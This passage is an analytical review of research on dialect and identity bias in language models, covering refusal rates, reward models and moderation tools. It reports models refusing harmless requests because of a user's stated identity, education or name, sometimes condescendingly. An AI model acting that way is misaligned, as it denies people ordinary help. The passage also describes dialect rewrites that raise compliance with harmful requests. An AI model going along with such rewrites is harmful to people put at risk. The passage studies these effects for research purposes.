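The changes were generally smaller in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, with exceptions such as Gemma 3 4B, which answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after fine-tuning in that language. The main experiments changed the models quite strongly. With gentler settings, the Hindi-tuned Gemma 3 1B answered 44.8% of harmful English requests, compared with 76.8% in the main experiments and 30.2% before fine-tuning.

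Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety. Developers who fine-tuned a model on AAE and improved its accuracy on ReDial would still need to test whether it refused harmful requests in both AAE and SAE. AAE's closeness to SAE would not guarantee safety, since fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on English examples alone more than doubled the share of harmful English requests it answered. Hawkins and colleagues did not test any English dialects.

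### How models judge people who write in AAE

Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models by asking them to describe the person who wrote a tweet in either SAE or AAE. The models associated AAE with negative traits. They also showed bias against AAE speakers in hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions.

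The models described African Americans more positively when a prompt named their race than when it used AAE. Haq and Saldías note that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. Training had apparently improved what the models said about Black people as a group without removing the prejudice that AAE triggered.

A wider contrast doesn't show that human feedback made the prejudice worse. Suppose the average favorability of a model's descriptions of Black people, on a scale from −5 to 5, rises from −1 to 2 when the prompt names their race but stays at −2 when only AAE implies it. The contrast grows from 1 point to 4, but the model describes AAE speakers as negatively as before. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differed from earlier models in ways other than their use of human feedback, so comparing them with those models can't isolate its effect.

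Newer models show a similar contrast. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, each written in both SAE and AAE. The table shows how much more or less often they answered yes for the AAE version.

| Judgement | Average difference for AAE, in points | Models with a difference in this direction |
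|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by an average of 3.1 points. Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning has overcorrected a bias that is easy to check for and left dialect bias largely untouched. The results fit this explanation, but the study couldn't test it because it included no base models.

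The dialect results come from more than 144,000 answers but only 35 pairs of texts. The AAE versions also contained forms such as "ain't" and "gon'", which could make a text seem casual as well as dialectal. Informality might therefore explain part of the large difference in professional tone, but it is a much weaker reason to judge someone less intelligent or less employable.

Refusals may also have affected the results. Three Gemini models gave usable answers to only 75% to 80% of the questions in the dialect experiment, mainly because they refused to judge negative traits. Törnberg left the missing answers out of the analysis. Safety training may have stopped these models from expressing some biased judgements without changing the associations behind them.

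The way a question is asked can also affect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* used rating scales and found more bias when models compared an AAE tweet with its SAE version than when they rated each separately. A model that ranks job applicants against one another might therefore disadvantage AAE speakers more than one that scores each application alone.

Varieties other than AAE are also affected. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the matched-guise method to judgements about housing, using SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They attribute the bias they found to both the racial identity a variety signals and its prestige. Pidgin has less prestige than Nigerian Standard English, so the two need separate tests.

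### How speakers rated ChatGPT's replies

Fleisig and colleagues asked people to judge replies to everyday messages, such as family news and travel tips, written in their own variety of English. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, GPT models' replies to the other eight varieties were rated 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 9% worse for comprehension and 15% worse for condescension.

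Native speakers are well placed to notice a patronising reply, but each group rated only replies to its own variety. Some of the difference in ratings could come from how strictly each group used the scale, or from the messages, which weren't matched across varieties. The ratings also come from finished chatbots, so they can't show whether alignment caused the problems.

When asked to imitate the user's variety of English, GPT-3.5 gave replies that contained more stereotypes and showed poorer comprehension. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5's and showed better comprehension, but their stereotyping was 18% worse.

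GPT-3.5 mostly replied in standard English when it was not told to imitate the variety used in the message. The researchers chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in about 50 messages and the replies. For Standard American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages. The figure was 72% for standard British English, but only 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English, and 3% for both African American English and Singapore English. Replies tended to keep more features of varieties with more potential speakers, perhaps because the model had been trained on more text in those varieties.

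Alignment probably contributes to models' tendency to reply in SAE to users who write in AAE, since *Answering in the User's Variety* reports that DPO affects models' style. Such a reply is not necessarily a failure, because these users may be happy to read standard English and could find an imitation of AAE insulting.

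## Do models refuse dialectal requests more often, or less?

In the most direct comparison so far, a chat model failed to carry out harmless requests about equally often in AAE and SAE. Statements about the user had a larger effect. Some models refused more often when a prompt gave the user's race, described the user as an uneducated foreigner or contained a Muslim name. Three of eight models from 2023 and 2024 complied clearly more often with harmful requests after GPT-4 reworded them in dialect. All the dialect results come from finished chat models, so they don't isolate the effect of safety tuning.

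### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

Haq and Saldías took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts that researchers use to test models for bias. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to write a one-sentence response to each.

Three versions of the prompt described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three gave no personal details and had the instruction in AAE, Singlish or SAE, with the SAE version as the control. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the sentence, out of 2,201 attempts with each version.

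| Version of the prompt | Evasive replies | Policy refusals | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Stated White identity | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE instruction, no stated identity | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| SAE instruction, no stated identity (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish instruction, no stated identity | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

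Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates in AAE and Singlish as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets a model to answer requests its safety training should make it refuse. They argue that safety filters react to explicit words such as "Black" but miss the same identity when only dialect implies it, so users who write in a group's dialect get better service than users who say they belong to the group.

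For AAE, the large drop in the failure rate appears to come from removing the stated Black identity, not from the dialect. In the control, which keeps the instruction in SAE, removing that identity lowers the rate by 24.4 percentage points. Changing the instruction from SAE to AAE then raises it by 0.9 points.

Haq and Saldías put the SAE control in the same "implicit" group as the two dialects, so their comparison with the stated-identity group doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. They report that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 99.88% lower in the implicit group. That figure estimates the change for an individual sentence, after allowing for large differences between sentences. In the raw counts, the odds were 87% lower. The raw odds were also 82% lower in the SAE control than in the version with a stated White identity, although neither version contains dialect.

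The small difference between AAE and the control could be due to chance. Gemma failed 119 times with the AAE instruction and 100 times with the control. If the two sets of replies were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five (p ≈ 0.19). McNemar's test would suit the paired design better, but it requires the number of sentences that failed in both versions, which can't be worked out from the totals. The gap would be statistically significant under that test if at least 63 of the 100 sentences that failed in the control also failed in AAE. Even then, the result wouldn't show that AAE works as a jailbreak, because Gemma failed more often with it.

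With the Singlish instruction, however, Gemma failed only 18 times, 82 fewer than with the control, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. But removing the stated Singaporean identity accounts for 14.3 points of the 18-point difference between the two Singaporean versions, and changing SAE to Singlish accounts for the other 3.7.

It is also unclear whether Singlish itself caused that last drop. Haq and Saldías used only one instruction in each variety. The Singlish instruction uses the word "answer" where the SAE one uses "response", and even this small difference could affect how often a model requests the rest of the sentence. Testing several instructions in each variety, including an SAE one that uses "answer", would show whether the dialect or the word choice mattered.

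### Did dialect get past a safety filter?

If dialect disabled a safety filter, explicit policy refusals should have been rarer in dialect than in the control. Gemma gave five in the control, three in AAE and two in Singlish, too few to compare. Nearly all the other failures were evasions, which may only have been responses to prompts that looked incomplete, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical".

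Haq and Saldías answer this objection by noting that every version contained the same unfinished sentences. If Gemma asked for clarification only because the sentences were unclear, it should have asked equally often in each version. The researchers also found 706 sentences that Gemma completed in some versions but not in others, and concluded that the stated identity was the most likely trigger.

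Only the text around the unfinished sentence changed. After a personal introduction, half a sentence may look more like a message sent too early, and Gemma could then ask for the rest for reasons unrelated to safety training. The 706 sentences don't help to decide between the two explanations, because they contain all the differences already visible in the table. A sentence that always succeeds or always fails can't contribute to a difference between versions.

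The user's stated race affected Gemma's responses. Its failure rate was 8.3 points higher when the prompt called the user Black than when it called him White, although the two prompts differed by a single word. Whatever the cause, a Black user who mentioned his race would have to repeat or complete his request more often. A prompt that gave only the user's job would help show how much of the remaining increase comes from race and how much from any personal detail.

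Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect users get blunter, less "sanitised" answers. They scored each answer with a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to express a negative view of a person or group, then subtracted the score for the original Wikipedia text. Answers to the AAE instruction scored 0.006 higher than answers to the SAE control, and answers to the Singlish instruction scored 0.016 higher. Both differences are small. The paper reports larger shifts for politics and religion, but those figures again combine the control with the dialects.

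One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a former US congressman who went to prison. The paper quotes a mention of his conviction as typical of the blunter dialect answers, but in its table of replies, that wording appears in Qwen's answer to the SAE control. Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction omitted both his conviction and his prison sentence.

Finally, the test was narrow. The instruction was in dialect, but the sentence to be completed was always in standard English. None of the tasks was harmful, and Haq and Saldías acknowledge that they don't know whether their result would extend to malicious requests. They see the effect of just a few words of dialect as a sign that the safeguards are fragile. But for AAE those few words made almost no difference, and a whole message in AAE might have a different effect.

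### Biographies

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, also told models about the user, but in more detail, by putting a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions refused.

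| Person in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused users whose biographies described them as less educated foreigners three times as often as users without a biography. No other biography raised any model's refusal rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. All three models tested are now several generations old.

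The biographies varied in both language and content. A Texan with little schooling writes that "my talkin' ain't always proper", while a Russian villager and an Indian astrophysicist write learner English. The questions were always in standard English. Non-standard wording alone doesn't seem to have made Claude refuse, because its refusal rates for less educated Americans and more educated foreigners stayed close to its rate without a biography. But these averages also include biographies in more standard English, which could hide a small effect.

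A second experiment gives better evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that used very similar language and differed only in the person's education. On the science questions, Claude chose the right answer 94.8% of the time for an educated Iranian and 69.3% of the time for a less educated one. For the American pair, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. Refusals lower accuracy just as wrong answers do. Claude was therefore responding mainly to what the biography said about the person, and little education and a foreign background together lowered accuracy far more than little education alone.

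Claude refused to explain a process used in nuclear power plants to one less educated user, saying that doing so would be "illegal and unethical". It told another that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music. It also avoided topics such as anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Claude answered these questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

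The layout of the prompt may explain some replies. The biography came directly before the question and wasn't marked as a description of the user. In one reply Claude spoke as the villager, saying that people in its village didn't worry about complicated money matters, so it may have taken the biography as a character to play. Misreading the prompt this way would still be a failure, but a different one from withholding information for safety reasons.

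Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and judged 43.74% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of the mocking replies imitated dialect or broken English, so the way a user writes can affect the tone of a refusal even if it has little effect on how often the model refuses.

### Names

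The clearest examples of models refusing harmless text on safety grounds come from a study of names. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) wrote harmless unfinished sentences that touched on familiar stereotypes, such as one about a person getting into a plane. They inserted names associated with different groups into each sentence, which gave 1,792 prompts. Four Llama models responded to every prompt three times. Two people labelled each of the 21,504 replies, and a third settled disagreements.

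Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 44% of the prompts on safety grounds. In about a fifth of those refusals, the explanation contained a harmful assumption. For example, when the sentence was about Mohammed signing his children up for something, the model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence, but for John it suggested an art class. A toxicity classifier flagged none of the replies, because the refusals were polite.

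Prompts with Muslim names had the highest refusal rates and those with White American names the lowest. Excluding refusals with harmful explanations, the 70B model refused 40% of prompts with Muslim names and 26% of those with White American names. For the 13B model, the figures were 27% and 4%. Common names such as Mohammed and Fatima led to more refusals than rarer ones such as Jafar.

Haq and Saldías combined requests for more information with safety refusals in their main analysis and separated them only afterwards. Chehbouni and colleagues counted the two separately, and the requests for more information made up no more than 4% of any model's replies. Most of the Llama 2 failures therefore cited safety, while most of Gemma's did not.

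The comparison with an older model also suggests that safety training caused the refusals. Llama 1, which had much less safety training, never refused, but it gave harmful answers to 6% of the prompts, while the Llama 2 chat models gave almost none. The models also differ in pretraining and instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Still, a refusal that mentions violence in reply to an innocent sentence is hard to explain by anything other than safety training.

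These studies show that models may refuse because of what a prompt's content indicates about the identity of the user or someone in the text. They don't show that dialect has the same effect, because a person can write in AAE without giving a name, biography or race, and a person named Mohammed can write in SAE.

### Over-refusal tests rarely include dialect

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, one of the best known, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists XSTest's categories, which include words with two meanings, figurative language, historical events and questions about privacy, but no variety of English. OR-Bench, a larger test, sorts its prompts by the kind of harm they resemble, not by variety of English.

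A model can therefore do well on these tests and still refuse dialect users too often. Speakers could translate XSTest's 250 safe prompts into AAE or Singlish, but some prompts might no longer work. For instance, a prompt that relies on the double meaning of "kill" tests nothing if the dialect version uses another word.

Tests that break down their results usually do so by the group a prompt mentions. Side-by-side comparisons of dialect are much rarer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused 2.80% of harmless BOLD prompts and that models were especially cautious about prominent identity groups. This caution helps explain why a stated race might matter in such tests, but it doesn't measure the effect of writing in AAE.

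*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested three models on paired AAE and SAE tweets. When Llama 3.1 8B rated the tweets one at a time, its refusal rate was 3 points higher for AAE. Its refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging people. The other two models, a small GPT-4 model and DeepSeek-V3, almost never refused. Declining to judge a stranger's character from a tweet may be the right response. The result is also weak evidence about how Llama would treat an AAE speaker who asked it for help, because the tweets were text to be judged and their writers weren't asking for anything.

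Lim and colleagues measured wrongful refusals of Singlish prompts, but without SAE versions their test can't show a dialect gap.

### Harmful requests in dialect, slang and misspelled English

Xie and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for harmful requests. Their benchmark contains the 440 requests that Fraser and Hawkins used, ten for each of 44 kinds of potentially unsafe request. They had GPT-4 rewrite every request in several styles, including "uncommon dialects", slang and misspelled English, and gave the results to eight chat models. The table shows the percentage of original requests that each model answered and the change in percentage points for each style.

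| Model | Original | Uncommon dialects | Slang | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +14 | +12 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +9 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0 | −11 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +12 | 0 | +1 |
| Average change | – | +5 | +1 | +3 |

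GPT-4o answered 30% of the original requests and 44% of the dialect versions. At the other extreme, Gemma 7B answered slightly fewer of the dialect versions than of the originals.

Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. With 440 requests, a compliance rate of 30% has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 440) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3 points if they are treated as independent, so changes of less than about 6 points are hard to distinguish from zero. By this rough standard, the dialect increases for GPT-4o, OpenChat and Llama 3 70B are clear, and GPT-3.5's is borderline. The other four models may not have changed at all. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it would need the result for each request.

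The average increase of 5 points is also uncertain. Based on the variation among the eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. All eight models received the same GPT-4 rewrites, so any odd wording in them would have affected every result. Xie and colleagues also generated most of the replies at a temperature of 0.7, at which some answers change from one run to the next.

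Misunderstanding is unlikely to have caused the clear increases in compliance that some models showed. The benchmark counts a reply as compliance only if it gives real help with the request, and it counts a nonsensical reply as a refusal, so a model that failed to understand dialect would seem to comply less. The judge, a version of Mistral 7B trained on human labels, compared each reply with the original request, not the rewritten one. If GPT-4 accidentally made a request milder when rewriting it, a reply would therefore count as compliance only if it also helped with the original.

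This makes it more likely that the models' refusals failed to carry over to the new wording. However, the study didn't test versions of the models without safety training, so it can't show how much of the increase in compliance comes from that training. Results for Mistral 7B and OpenChat suggest that training after the base model matters. Both come from Mistral base models of the same size and complied with the original requests at nearly the same rate, but only OpenChat complied more often when the requests were in dialect.

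Slang and misspellings had no consistent effect on compliance across models. Slang raised GPT-4o's compliance by 12 points and lowered Mistral's by 11. Misspellings had almost no effect on five models but raised Gemma's compliance by 12 points. A test of one model with one kind of non-standard text is therefore a poor guide to other models or other kinds of text.

Other changes of style had effects as large as those of dialect. Technical vocabulary increased compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Turning commands into questions reduced compliance by an average of 4 points. If a rewrite in dialect also turns a command into a question, the question form could partly cancel the effect of the dialect. To measure the effect of dialect alone, researchers need to keep the sentence type the same.

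Xie and colleagues also reported a single score for "uncommon dialects", which can't be separated into results for AAE, Singlish or any other variety. They adapted their rewriting method from earlier work that used dialect and slang to attack models. GPT-4's rewrites may exaggerate a dialect or mix features that no speaker would combine.

Not every increase in compliance is a safety failure. The 44 categories include legal and financial advice, which many developers allow their models to give. For example, a request to draft a lease counts as potentially unsafe. Separate results for dialect requests about serious crimes and those for ordinary advice would show how much of the increase matters.

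Lower refusal rates could help dialect users with harmless requests and put them at greater risk with harmful ones. Gemma 3's few failures in Singlish and GPT-4o's extra compliance in "uncommon dialects" would both fit this pattern. But the two results come from different models, kinds of text and definitions of refusal, so they can't be combined as evidence that any one model became more lenient in dialect.

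*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 risky prompts, some in uncommon dialects. Refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These rates cover all the prompts together, so they don't show whether dialect changes how often models refuse.

Its successor, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), has newer prompts in several languages. Most models were less safe in languages other than English, but that result doesn't show how they treat different varieties of English. The researchers also found that the filters around commercial models blocked unsafe requests effectively, but didn't measure how many harmless requests they blocked.

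## Do reward models and harm detectors misread dialect?

Reward models and harm detectors can both misread dialect. All 17 reward models in one test were less accurate at picking the better of two answers when the text was in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points. It is less clear whether reward models score AAE itself lower than SAE, because the results vary with the source of the dialect text. Early harm detectors labelled AAE tweets as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, but tests of current detectors on English dialects are hard to find. All these studies examine the scoring tools, so any effect on a chat model's refusals is an inference.

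### How a scoring error spreads

| Tool and use | Possible effect if it misreads dialect |
|---|---|
| Reward model, during preference tuning | The chat model learns to give worse answers to dialect prompts, or to avoid writing in dialect |
| Detector, on training text | Dialect text disappears from the data before training starts |
| Detector, on users' messages | The chatbot blocks harmless messages in dialect or lets harmful ones through |
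| Detector, on replies in a safety test | A model that writes in dialect seems less safe than it is, or its harmful replies pass as safe |

Developers can replace a detector that blocks messages, but a reward model's errors can become part of the chat model's parameters through training. Errors in a safety test spread less directly, by influencing developers' choice of which model to release.

Developers may use the same detector for several of these jobs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how widely researchers use Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, to measure toxic output from language models. If developers use the same detector to filter a model's training text and grade its replies, the grades will not reveal the detector's mistakes.

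A reward model's scores are used to compare different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a chat model produces two equally good replies to an AAE message, one in AAE and one in SAE. If the reward model scores the AAE reply 0.5 lower, the preference formula gives that reply a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38 of being the better one, when it should be 0.5. Further training on these scores then makes AAE replies rarer.

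If the reward model instead takes 0.5 off every answer to an AAE prompt, the difference between two answers, A and B, stays the same:

(r(A) − 0.5) − (r(B) − 0.5) = r(A) − r(B)

Such a shift has little or no effect on what the chat model learns. An experiment is therefore more informative about training if it changes the dialect of the answer than if it changes only the dialect of the prompt.

### Picking the better answer

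Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Some labels come from human judgements, and others from the assumption that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. The team removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items about helpfulness, safety and other qualities.

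A program then converted the prompts and answers into AAE. It applied ten grammatical rules and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. Three AAE speakers had found each grammatical rule at least 91.4% accurate. In an earlier check of the respelling rules on social media posts, linguistics students who speak AAE rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

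A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE than in SAE, by between 1 and 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Average accuracy was about 78% in SAE and 74% in AAE, so the models made nearly a fifth more errors in AAE.

Some of these errors favoured unsafe answers. In SAE, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied the PIN for a partner's iPhone, but in AAE it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Another item asked where to have a sick dog put down, and only the dialect of the answers differed between versions, not the prompt. A second reward model scored a sympathetic answer that recommended a vet higher in SAE, but a bare refusal higher in AAE. Training on the first error would encourage harmful compliance, and training on the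 second would encourage over-refusal. Mire and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't indicate which error is more common.

Mire and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from reward models' training data, in which a dialect classifier found little AAE. The conversion may also contribute. The team assumes that the better answer is still better after conversion, but awkward grammar and spelling could blur the difference between two answers. Adding a similar number of random misspellings to the SAE text would help show how much of the loss is specific to AAE.

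### Do reward models favour SAE?

Mire and colleagues next compared the scores each model gave to the same text in SAE and AAE. They report the average difference as an effect size, d, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means the SAE version scored higher.

On the converted text, d was positive for every model, from 0.44 to 1.03. The team then repeated the comparison with 2,365 AAE texts that people had written or spoken, each paired with an SAE version that other people had written. This time, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two had no significant preference. The table shows five of the 17 models.

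| Reward model | Accuracy in SAE | Change in AAE, in points | d, converted text | d, human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 79% | −2 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 72% | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |

RM-Mistral had the strongest preference for SAE on converted text and almost none on human-written text. The converted text's unnatural wording may have lowered its scores, regardless of how the models score real AAE. But the human-written texts also differ from what reward models usually score. Most are tweets, which the team had to score with an empty prompt because they were not answers to anything. A reward model might give AAE lower scores in a chatbot's answer even if it doesn't in a tweet. Settling the question would require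 AAE speakers to rewrite chatbot answers, which Mire and colleagues recommend as a next step.

A second analysis of the human-written texts was inconclusive. The team used a classifier to estimate how strongly each text resembled AAE and compared that estimate with the reward score. As the resemblance increased, scores fell for nine models and rose for the other eight.

The last experiment tested whether reward models adjust to the user's dialect by favouring AAE answers to AAE prompts and SAE answers to SAE prompts. All 17 models scored SAE answers higher in both cases. The average preference for SAE was 0.62 standard deviations for SAE prompts and 0.57 for AAE prompts, so the user's dialect made almost no difference. Training with these scores would push a chat model towards SAE replies, which fits the low rate at which GPT-3.5 kept AAE features in its replies.

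A program again converted these answers, so the size of the preference may not hold for natural AAE. Not every AAE speaker would object to the outcome, either. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE.

### When only the prompt changes

Yang tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found no consistent preference for SAE. The prompts were 1,200 ReDial reasoning problems, each in SAE and in the version that AAE speakers had written. The answer, y, was the correct solution and stayed the same. The dialect gap for each problem was

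Δr = r(SAE prompt, y) − r(AAE prompt, y)

Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant average gap. Five gave higher scores after the SAE prompt and three after the AAE prompt. Across all the models, scores were higher with SAE prompts for programming problems and with AAE prompts for logic and planning problems, while the difference for mathematics was not significant.

The effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations on each task when Yang combined the models. The published test statistics imply larger gaps for some individual models, up to about 0.42 standard deviations.

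The preference can reverse depending on which model a reward model is built on. Of two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the one built on a base version of Llama scored answers to SAE prompts higher. The one built on the instruction-tuned version, which was already aligned, scored answers to AAE prompts higher.

The table sets these results beside two of the comparisons by Mire and colleagues.

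| | Mire and colleagues, chatbot answers | Mire and colleagues, tweets and other texts | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the AAE | Program | People | People |
| What changes | The answer | The whole text, with no prompt | The prompt |
| Higher scores with SAE | 17 of 17 models | 6 of 17 | 5 of 10 |
| Higher scores with AAE | None | 9 of 17 | 3 of 10 |
| No significant difference | None | 2 of 17 | 2 of 10 |

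The two studies disagree much less when the AAE comes from people, because both then find preferences in both directions. The difference in design probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. A reward model's task is to judge the answer, so it can have a strong preference about the answer's dialect and hardly react to the question's. Yang's experiment used the same single answer to each problem throughout, so it could not detect a preference for SAE replies or test whether dialect leads a reward model to pick a worse answer. The 4-point loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is therefore compatible with Yang's results.

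Yang also scored single words and word fragments as one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that any penalty for dialect doesn't come simply from dialect words scoring poorly on their own. That conclusion is reasonable, but "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English, and some of the difference may reflect the subject matter of the SAE texts, which include many mathematics and programming problems.

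Neither study trained a chat model with the reward models it tested. Bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the chat model, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling, so the practical effect of a 4-point loss is unknown.

### How detectors learned to flag AAE

The evidence on harm detectors goes back further. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of AAE with toxicity. Detectors trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in AAE or came from people who identified as African American. That year, Davidson and colleagues trained detectors on five Twitter datasets and found that all five predicted abuse more often in AAE tweets than in SAE ones.

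Two collections of tweets can differ in content, so a higher flagging rate for one doesn't prove error. Sap and colleagues found stronger evidence by telling some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so part of the problem lay in how people had read them. But some annotators may have become too lenient once they knew the dialect, so the changed labels were not necessarily all more accurate.

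Bias in the labels is hard to notice because developers usually test a detector against labels from the same source. Suppose annotators wrongly call 5% of harmless SAE tweets and 10% of harmless AAE tweets offensive. A detector that reproduces their labels perfectly will score 100% on the test while flagging harmless AAE tweets at twice the rate of harmless SAE tweets. Training on more data labeled the same way won't correct the bias.

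Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' attitudes. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators can therefore train a detector to flag AAE speakers and miss abuse aimed at them.

### Tests of current moderation systems

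Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They also flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and replies that argued against hate speech, but they missed hateful messages that contained no slurs. These errors matter to many AAE speakers, but they concern vocabulary and topic, and a sentence can use AAE grammar without any of those words. The two services with known model dates used versions from 2023.

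Newer guard models are language models trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. At least one large study has tested them on Singlish. For *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues built the RabakBench benchmark from 1,341 Singlish texts. Most came from local web forums, either verbatim or reworded as requests. Language models generated the other 22% by searching for wording that existing detectors would misclassify. Human reviewers removed implausible texts.

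The team tested 13 moderation systems and reported their F1 scores. The table shows eight of them and also includes a calculation for a hypothetical detector that labels everything unsafe.

| System | F1 on Singlish |
|---|---|
| Imaginary detector that flags every text | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 |
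| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 |

The imaginary detector comes first because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. If it flags them all, it catches every unsafe text and is right 76.6% of the time, so its F1 is

2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) ≈ 0.867

A guard model can therefore get a high F1 on this benchmark while raising many false alarms, so the scores are little evidence of how often it would block harmless Singlish. Chua and colleagues report that most of the systems flagged a phrase about jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, Singapore's metro, as a serious sign of self-harm, although Singlish speakers may use it to express frustration.

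The size of any dialect gap is also uncertain. Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 86.1 on standard English benchmarks with its 47.3 on RabakBench. But the lower figure is an average over Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and WildGuard scored only 2.3 in Tamil. Its Singlish score was 78.9, about 7 points below its standard English average. DuoGuard fell much further, from 74.9 in standard English to 42.3 in Singlish. Even these gaps may not be due to dialect alone, because the benchmarks contain different texts and RabakBench includes some designed to defeat detectors.

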